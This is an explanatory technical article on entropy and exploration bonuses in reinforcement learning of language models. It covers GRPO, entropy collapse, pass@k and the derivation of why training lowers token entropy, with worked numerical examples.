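# Entropy and exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning of language models

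## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning, and where exploration enters

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring its actions, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models it comes after pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with unit tests. The model usually gets better at these problems, while its repeated attempts at any one problem become more alike. Developers therefore often add a term to the training objective that rewards randomness, novelty or variety rather than correctness. Such a term is called an entropy bonus or an exploration bonus.

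A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule, from situation to probabilities, a policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next situation is always the current text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A language model answering a single question therefore encounters only the text it samples itself, whereas a robot repeating a movement may slip and discover something by accident.

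### One training step

A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek then used at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the GRPO settings used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step sampled 16 complete responses, or rollouts, to each of 32 questions. A rule-based verifier compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the submitted code against test cases, to produce a correctness score called the task reward. Over the run, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

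GRPO does not use the rewards directly. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and computes an advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a pointless digression in a correct solution becomes more likely, just as the decisive step does. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well a partial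 response is going. GRPO doesn't use this second network, which saves a lot of memory.

The update itself works on a ratio, the probability that the current policy gives a token divided by the probability it had when the model sampled the rollout. For token $t$ of rollout $i$ on question $q$:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Training then pushes up the average, over tokens and rollouts, of

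$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

With this rule, called clipping, the expression becomes constant once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$ for a token with a positive advantage, so the token gets no further push. If the advantage is negative, the push stops once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. At the first update after sampling, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so clipping only matters when a developer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training split 8,192 rollouts across 16 updates.

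Because the limit is proportional to a token's current probability, it leaves unlikely tokens less room to rise. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The choice of $\varepsilon$ varies widely in practice. DeepSeek set it to 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of the later DeepSeek-R1 model, because a low value cut off the gradient for many tokens.

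Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, a charge for moving away from the probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) *DeepSeekMath* estimates the charge at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

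which is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere. Its coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's was 0.001, and every 400 steps the latest policy became the new reference, so the anchor itself moved.

The penalty on divergence from the reference model is optional. *DAPO* drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that without the penalty, the policy may drift into incoherent text. Removing it also affects randomness. As Taricco (2026) shows in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the divergence equals a measure of how improbable the policy's choices are under the reference model,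 minus the policy's own entropy, or randomness. Penalizing the divergence therefore includes a small reward for randomness. Without the penalty, the model can move away from the reference model's behavior more freely, but it also loses an incentive to keep its outputs varied.

### Token entropy and pass@k

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. For next-token probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

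$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 0.80 nats. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give about 0.15 nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it is an effective number of choices. It is exactly 3 for three equally likely tokens, about 2.2 for the first distribution and about 1.17 for the second. A policy that chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Yang and colleagues cite for the Llama-3 model, would have an entropy of about 11.8 nats.

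In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure entropy during a training run by averaging it over every position in the sampled responses and over a batch of training prompts. In their runs without any control on entropy, the average fell to near zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

Token entropies add up along a response, so a thousand tokens averaging 0.15 nats each give about 150 nats for the whole text. That corresponds to an astronomically large number of possible wordings, though all of them may follow the same method. Taricco therefore distinguishes token entropy from the diversity of complete responses and warns that high token entropy need not mean useful exploration. Low token entropy is also ambiguous, because it can come from justified confidence or from narrowing too early.

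A second measure looks at results. The probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct goes by the name pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it: draw $n$ samples per problem, with $n \ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

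The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating the success rate as $\hat p = c/n$ and computing $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ instead gives a biased result. With one correct sample in ten and $k = 5$, this shortcut gives 0.41, while the proper estimate is 0.50. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates that the estimator requires the samples to be independent draws from the model and $n$ to be reasonably large relative to $k$.

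Unlike ordinary accuracy, pass@k is sensitive to variety in a model's attempts. For example, a model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest scores 0.50 whether it gets one attempt or eight. A model that has a 0.3 probability of solving any problem on each attempt scores 0.30 with one attempt and 0.94 with eight. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities when the model writes. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt among the $k$, which is true where a verifier exists but often false for an ordinary user.

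### Learning only from what the model samples

GRPO has nothing to work with when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward. Each equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the task part of the update. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

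The chance that a group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones is 83% at a pass rate of 0.2, under 8% at 0.01, and under 1% at 0.001. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula for this chance to identify pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 as the range where the signal is reliable. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation still leaves an expected correctness signal that shrinks in proportion to the pass rate as successes become rare.

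As training proceeds, some prompts become too easy to provide a useful signal. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with every rollout correct kept rising during training, so it discards groups with uniform results and samples more until the batch is full. Other prompts are too hard. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems the model almost never solves, and plain GRPO solved only about 35% of that study's hard set within 16 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, lists the variance within groups as the first thing to check when a run's reward stays at zero. More sampling helps only slowly. If the probability of success is one in ten thousand, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 7,000 rollouts.

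Learning from scored samples alone can also take many attempts. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, trained a model with GRPO on six text-adventure games, which raised its average normalised score from 18.5 to 29.9. Another procedure let the model read the record of its earlier attempts at a game before trying again, then trained the resulting gains into its weights. It reached 43.8 with about 57 times fewer attempts. This procedure could carry the games' written responses over from one attempt to the next, while GRPO carries over only which attempts scored better, so the gap does not measure exploration alone.

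A pretrained language model begins reinforcement learning with strong habits. In classical reinforcement learning, as the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes it, an agent starts from a random policy and goes through many worthless situations before it finds anything good. Such an agent performs badly at first but has no preferences to overcome. A pretrained model writes grammatical text and plausible solutions from the outset, whereas a thousand tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would never form a correct proof. But the model's probabilities also make some approaches very likely and others extremely rare, so its rollouts mostly repeat the likely ones. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the initial model almost never samples a rewarded response, GRPO and PPO make no progress. *Expanding LLM Agent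 Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) makes the same observation about models that act over many steps, where even methods meant to prevent collapse usually need at least one of the $k$ attempts to succeed.

Researchers disagree about how far ordinary training gets beyond these habits. One view is that it only sharpens the model, raising the probability of solutions the model could already reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models beat their base models when the number of attempts, $k$, was small and lost to them when it was large, and that the base models could already sample the trained models' reasoning paths. Tuyls and colleagues saw a similar pattern under plain GRPO. However, *MAG* (2026) reports that GRPO raised a web-browsing agent's success within six attempts from 14.4% to 21.3%, a gap that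 would not be expected if training only sharpened the model. The 95% interval on that gain runs from 1.2 to 13.2 points, and six attempts are few, so the result does not exclude a reversal at larger $k$. It does count against the idea that a gain in single-attempt accuracy must narrow the model's range.

### Where a developer can intervene

*DeepSeekMath* compares several training methods, all of which multiply the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability by a coefficient that depends on the reward and the algorithm. A developer who wants more exploration can add a separate term to the loss that acts on the token probabilities regardless of the verifier's result. The usual example is an entropy term, which directly rewards token entropy. The developer can also alter the rule that turns advantages into coefficients, for instance by changing the clipping limits. A third option is to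 change the reward before GRPO computes advantages, by adding a bonus for responses that differ from earlier ones (a novelty bonus) or from others in the same group (a diversity bonus). The choice of prompts and the sampling temperature also affect exploration, but they change the data rather than the objective.

A term such as the KL penalty can go in either the reward or the loss. With PPO, developers usually subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO includes it in the loss instead, so that it stays out of the advantage calculation.

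Entropy and exploration bonuses were used in reinforcement learning before language models. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Taricco traces to information theory and earlier work on control, maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Another approach, optimism about the unknown, counts the agent's visits to each situation and gives it a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. Curiosity methods don't need counts. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a 2017 method that rewarded agents for errors in their own predictions, and a 2018 method, random network distillation, that measured surprise using a randomly initialised network. Researchers developed these methods largely for games and simulated control, where a novel situation is comparatively easy to define.

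An auxiliary term is anything added to the loss or the reward that does not measure task success. It has its own gradient or its own share of the advantage, so the model learns from it as readily as from the verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a mild and deliberate case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next model DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The reasoning became easier to read, as intended, and DeepSeek measured a slight drop in performance. It is harder to tell what a bonus for entropy or novelty teaches the model besides the task, because many different behaviours can earn it. Yang and colleagues caution that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

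Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, a small novelty bonus can determine the whole update for a prompt on which every rollout fails, which is where exploration matters most. If all eight rollouts receive a reward of zero and one then gets a bonus of 0.05, the group's mean reward is 0.006 and its standard deviation is 0.017. The novel failure therefore receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would receive without the bonus, and the other seven receive −0.38. The accuracy recorded for the group is zero with or without the bonus.

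## Measuring entropy collapse and what it predicts

Recording token entropy takes little extra computation because the policy already computes the token probabilities. Verma calculates it with one line of code and considers it the most useful diagnostic in reinforcement learning. Verma describes a healthy policy as one that puts most of its probability on a few tokens but leaves some for alternatives. It is harder to say how many nats of entropy a healthy policy should have, or what falling entropy implies about accuracy. In 2025, a large set of training runs suggested an exact formula relating entropy to accuracy, and later experiments have narrowed the conditions under which it holds.

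### What to record during a run

Entropy figures from different projects are not always comparable. Cui and colleagues average over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Verma's code averages over every position in the batch, which gives long responses more weight. If one response has 100 tokens at 0.2 nats and another has 900 tokens at 0.6 nats, the first method gives 0.40 and the second 0.56. Under the second method, the reported entropy can change just because some responses get longer. With either method, it can also change when the mix of prompts changes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, kept the mix constant by sampling the same 200 prompts before training and at four later points.

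Average entropy also doesn't show how the entropy of individual tokens changes. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) found that tokens with very high entropy became more common between steps 140 and 220 of training a model that reasons about images, even though average entropy fell. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model mostly changed the entropy of tokens that already had high entropy, while low-entropy tokens barely changed. Logging several percentiles of token entropy would show such changes.

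It also helps to separate correct responses from wrong ones. For a given prompt, token entropy is a weighted average of the two:

$$H = p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct response. Suppose correct responses average 0.3 nats and wrong ones 0.6. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, overall entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.42 nats, although neither kind of response has become any less varied. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with six different objectives and found higher token entropy in wrong responses in all 12 cases they compared. The difference remained when they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, though in two cases the confidence interval included equality. Some of the entropy that a run loses is therefore just the disappearance of errors.

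Response length and the share of responses that contain a final answer should be logged alongside entropy. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share with an answer in the required format had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Entropy measurements alone would not have been enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

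### An exponential relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used no entropy term or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training added little accuracy.

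When they plotted validation accuracy $R$ against token entropy $H$, the points from each run lay close to a curve with two fitted coefficients:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Since $e^H$ is the effective number of choices per token, the formula makes accuracy fall in a straight line as that number grows. At zero entropy the policy has one choice left and accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b - a$. With made-up coefficients $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.70$, the curve gives these values:

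| Token entropy (nats) | Effective choices per token | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 37.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |

A developer could calculate both coefficients from the first two rows. Accuracy rose by 0.214 while the number of choices fell by 1.07, so $a$ is 0.20. Adding $0.20 \times 1.65$ to 0.370 then gives $b = 0.70$. Once entropy has fallen to 0.1 nats, the forecast is that accuracy can rise by only about two more percentage points, however long training continues.

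For the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. The curve stayed the same when they changed the method of computing advantages, which suggests that the coefficients depend on the model and its training data. Both coefficients changed smoothly with model size, so small models could help predict the ceiling of a larger one.

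### Where the relation fails

A close fit does not show that a model has to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other would give a smooth curve even if neither affected the other. A better test is to hold entropy steady and measure accuracy.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and added an entropy term that switched on whenever entropy fell below that value. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the term, although the exponential relation between entropy and accuracy implies that accuracy stays constant when entropy does.

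The benefit was small, however. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the controlled model scored 45.4% and ended at 0.31 nats, while GRPO with four updates per batch scored 45.0% and ended at 0.018. Jin and colleagues trained many other variants on the same problems, with entropies from 0.015 to 0.88 nats. All scored between 42% and 46%, compared with 20.4% for the untrained model. Over this range, entropy barely predicts average accuracy in mathematics.

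The relation also varied by task. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, the rank correlation between them would be −1. Jin and colleagues found −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but between −0.15 and 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the correlation was +0.63. The models had trained only on mathematics, so the programming and instruction results are side effects of that training. The correlations also depended on the metric. With pass@64 in place of average accuracy, all five mathematics correlations were positive, and the one for LiveCodeBench weakened to −0.19.

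Yu and colleagues' 2026 experiments with other objectives support the same conclusion. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet on MATH500 it scored 61.0% with the smaller model, against 63.8% for plain GRPO, and 71.0% with the larger, against 71.8%. Across all six objectives, final accuracy did not follow the order of entropy. Each run used a single random seed, and one question on an AIME test is worth 3.3 points, so the exact rankings deserve little weight. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) found that when training data were scarce, several methods kept entropy moderate but still scored well below its own method, which shapes how entropy changes over time.

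A theoretical paper offers a reason why the curve appears at all. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models training as a gradual shift of probability toward the solution strategies that succeed most often across all prompts. Over the middle part of training this gives

$$b - R \approx a\,e^{H/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ describes how quickly the number of available strategies grows as one accepts slightly worse ones. With $\kappa = 1$, this is the formula that Cui and colleagues fitted. But $H$ is now the entropy over strategies, which can move differently from token entropy. Liu also cites concurrent work proving that the relation is no longer exponential at the end of training. The ceiling $b - a$ comes from extending the curve to exactly that end.

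The fitted curve is therefore best used to forecast a run without entropy control, on the same model and data. A developer can use it to decide when more steps of the same recipe will no longer be worthwhile. It does not show that accuracy requires a loss of entropy, or that a different method would have the same ceiling. Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal, since researchers who used other models or trained on responses from a different policy had seen other entropy patterns.

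### Lost diversity spreads to unsolved questions

Average accuracy can improve while the set of questions a model can solve stops growing. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, looked for this during training. They counted the training questions that a run had solved at least once and compared this with the count for the unchanged base model, given the same number of samples. For example, if a run draws 16 samples per question in each epoch, ten epochs correspond to 160 samples per question from the base model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems.

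The trained model solved new questions faster than the base model at first, but its rate then dropped, and it eventually had solved fewer questions than the base model with equal sampling. This is surprising because GRPO gets no correctness signal from a question with only wrong answers. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would keep answering its unsolved questions as the base model does, and it could never fall behind.

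Song and colleagues therefore also counted how many different final answers each model had tried. On questions where every attempt so far had failed, the trained model had tried fewer answers than the base model. They concluded that when a model narrows its answers on solved questions, the narrowing carries over to unsolved ones. They then designed a bonus for rarely tried answers.

The two models may not have failed on the same questions, so part of that gap could reflect which questions remained. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping questions by how often the base model solved them. It sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models and found that the variety of final answers fell after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On hard questions, the trained models often settled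 on a wrong answer.

Liu's model shows how habits shared across questions can produce such a loss. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of questions, a second solves the other 30%, and neither works on the other's questions. A policy that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%. If training moves 95% of the probability to the first strategy, pass@1 rises to 68%, but pass@16 falls to 87% because the second strategy now appears in only one attempt in twenty. Liu proves that with a separate policy for every question and exact gradients, success would not fall on any question. Real models choose their approach partly based on the question, so the example exaggerates how uniformly they apply one habit.

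Trained models can fail on many questions that their base models solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave trained models and their base models hundreds or thousands of attempts per question. One version of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long training run, solved 48 questions that its base model didn't, but failed on 175 that its base model solved. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt each, and the base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

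In a separate run, Wu and colleagues tracked which OlympiadBench questions the model became able or unable to solve. After 30 steps, it had gained 13 questions and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. Such changes may not show in the total number solved. For example, another model and its base each solved 12 questions on one test, but only 10 were the same. Questions that a model solves very rarely will also appear as gains or losses by chance. A developer can estimate that noise by sampling the starting model twice and comparing the results.

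### Four measures of diversity

These studies use the word diversity for several properties, which do not always move together.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Average the uncertainty of each next-token distribution | Whether different tokens lead to different answers or methods |
| Lexical diversity | Compare the words and phrases in several responses | Whether responses with different wording make the same argument |
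| Distinct final answers | Group responses by their final answer | Different methods that reach the same answer |
| Distinct solution strategies | Have a person or another model group correct responses by method | Questions with too few correct responses to compare |

Token entropy and lexical diversity are the two most closely related measures. Jin and colleagues measured lexical diversity as the share of short word sequences that were unique among a model's responses. The rank correlation between this share and token entropy during training averaged 0.88 over four settings of the entropy term. This is good evidence that a low-entropy model repeats its wording, but lexical diversity cannot distinguish a new proof from a paraphrase of an old one.

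The variety of final answers can be measured by counting the distinct answers or by computing their entropy. If 24 of 32 responses give one answer and two other answers appear 4 times each, the entropy is about 0.74 nats. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that weights each response by its probability. On a question with one correct answer, answer entropy should fall as the model improves, so a fall is worrying mainly on questions the model still gets wrong.

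Wu and colleagues found two cases in which token entropy and answer entropy moved in opposite directions:

| Trained model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Both models' answers became more alike even as their token entropy rose, so a developer watching only token entropy would have thought they were exploring more widely. Much of the agreement came from the models answering correctly more often. Three other models in the study lost entropy by both measures.

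Strategy entropy and token entropy can also move in opposite directions. In one of Liu's simulations, entropy over strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 nats while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27, because the policy had more ways of writing out the remaining strategies. Sometimes the two measures agree. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) trained models with a reward for unusual solution ideas, and both token entropy and the range of ideas stayed higher than under GRPO.

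Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct solutions by their main method and converted the entropy of the groups into an effective number of strategies, as for tokens. Every trained model they could score had fewer effective strategies than its starting model, keeping between 84% and nearly 100% of them. Models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, but this comparison includes only five or six models at each size.

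*PrAg-PO* (2026) points out that entropy over complete responses is impractical to compute exactly for a language model. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) adds that most possible responses to a reasoning problem are wrong, so high entropy would mainly reflect variety among wrong responses.

### When to intervene

An early fall in token entropy while accuracy is still rising is a weak reason to change the objective. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that the largest reductions in this phase affected tokens unrelated to the task. Cui and colleagues' models also made most of their progress while entropy was falling fastest.

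A stronger case needs evidence that the model has lost something useful. Yu and colleagues call collapse harmful only when the model loses correct strategies and also has a lower pass@k at large $k$ or does worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Their GTPO runs, which kept the fewest strategies, nearly meet this definition. Single-attempt accuracy was close to that of plain GRPO, but pass@64 dropped from 92.8% to 85.6% in the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% in the larger.

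A developer can detect this by testing the current and starting models on the same questions, with the same number of samples and temperature. The developer has good reason to intervene if pass@1 has stopped improving and pass@k at large $k$ has fallen below the starting model's. Intervention is more urgent if the model also produces fewer different answers to the questions it has not solved, because later rollouts are then less likely to produce a first correct answer.

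The size of the loss matters too. Liu suggests reporting the largest margin by which the base model wins at any $k$. In published results that Liu reanalysed, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with GRPO beat its base model by 14.9 points with one attempt and by 3.0 with 64, but trailed it by 0.8 with 256. For a product that answers once, the 0.8-point loss would be a poor reason to give up single-attempt accuracy.

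Technical faults can also produce abnormal entropy. The software that samples rollouts may assign tokens slightly different probabilities than the software that computes the updates. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that as this mismatch grew in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, entropy sometimes collapsed and sometimes rose sharply. An entropy bonus would not fix the mismatch. It would also be a poor choice if the lack of varied answers from a model like ProRL's became a problem, because that model's token entropy had already risen.

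## Why training lowers entropy

GRPO's objective has no entropy term, yet training usually lowers entropy. Rewarding a token that the policy already prefers concentrates the distribution, which lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token spreads the distribution out and raises it. Correct responses tend to use tokens that the policy already prefers, so the first effect usually outweighs the second. A short derivation makes this precise, and researchers have since tested it in training runs.

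### The change in entropy after one update

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_i$. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, $\bar\delta = \sum_j p_j\delta_j$:

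$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)$$

The derivative of entropy with respect to $p_i$ is $-(\log p_i + 1)$. Because the changes in probability add up to zero, the 1 drops out:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i \log p_i\,\Delta p_i$$

Substituting the first result into the second gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i \log p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{i\sim p}(\log p_i,\ \delta_i)$$

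A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so entropy falls when the larger logit increases go to tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from a derivation by Jiacai Liu and connected it to the advantage.

If the policy samples token $k$ and the rollout has advantage $A$, one policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\delta_i = \eta A\,(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_i)$$

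where $\mathbb{1}[i=k]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the rest. Let $A_i$ be the advantage of choosing token $i$, and suppose these advantages average zero under the policy. Averaging over the tokens that the policy could have sampled then gives $\delta_i = \eta\,p_i A_i$, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{i\sim p}(\log p_i,\ p_i A_i)$$

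The derivation assumes that training can adjust each logit in each context independently. It also assumes that the step is small enough to ignore squared changes, that the contexts stay the same, and that no clipping, KL penalty or entropy term is active.

### Common and rare tokens

Take the earlier distribution of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.80 nats. Adding 0.5 to the common token's logit moves the probabilities to 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, and entropy falls to 0.64. Adding 0.5 to the rarest token's logit moves them to 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, and entropy rises to 0.88. A negative advantage lowers the sampled token's logit instead, which reverses both effects:

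| Sampled token | Advantage | Change to its logit | Entropy afterwards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (0.7) | Positive | +0.5 | 0.64 |
| Rare (0.1) | Positive | +0.5 | 0.88 |
| Common (0.7) | Negative | −0.5 | 0.94 |
| Rare (0.1) | Negative | −0.5 | 0.73 |

Penalizing a wrong answer can therefore lower entropy if the answer contained an unusual token, because the penalty removes an alternative. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, tested the four combinations by changing the clipping rule for one of them at a time. Entropy moved in the direction shown in the table each time.

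For a change to a single logit, the covariance formula reduces to

$$\Delta H \approx -\delta_k\,p_k(H + \log p_k)$$

Raising a token's logit therefore lowers entropy if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*). This threshold is one divided by the effective number of choices, which is 0.45 in the example.

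A real policy-gradient step changes all the logits at once, which moves the threshold. Writing $S_i = p_i(H + \log p_i)$, Wang and colleagues show that the change in entropy is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

The sum acts as a baseline, and rewarding a token lowers entropy only if the token's $S$ exceeds it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Raising only the middle token's logit lowers entropy, because its probability is above the single-logit threshold of 0.39. But a small complete update that rewards this token raises entropy slightly, because its $S$ is 0.011 and the baseline is 0.053.

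Frequent sampling of common tokens isn't enough to explain the loss of entropy. In the first example, sampling the common token with a positive advantage $A$ changes entropy by $-0.14\,\eta A$, while sampling either of the others changes it by about $+0.33\,\eta A$. Because the policy samples the common token 70% of the time, these changes cancel on average if every token has the same advantage, whether positive or negative. Entropy falls on average when more likely tokens tend to have higher advantages.

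Wang and colleagues' version needs only the probabilities at each position and the advantage of the sampled token. Cui and colleagues' formula also needs the advantages of tokens that the policy didn't sample, which GRPO never computes.

### Testing the derivation

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update from each batch. They recorded the covariance and the fall in entropy at every step, treating each complete response as one action. Both were large early in training, then shrank together, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, where the policy's preferred responses are less reliably correct. These matching trends are only moderate evidence, as is the curve relating entropy to accuracy.

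Wang and colleagues ran a stronger test by intervening on the updates. In responses with a positive advantage, entropy fell when they kept only the tokens with $S$ above zero and rose when they kept only those with $S$ below zero. Both results reversed in responses with a negative advantage. Averaged over a training batch, $S$ minus its baseline was about a thousand times smaller than $S$ itself, as expected from the cancellation.

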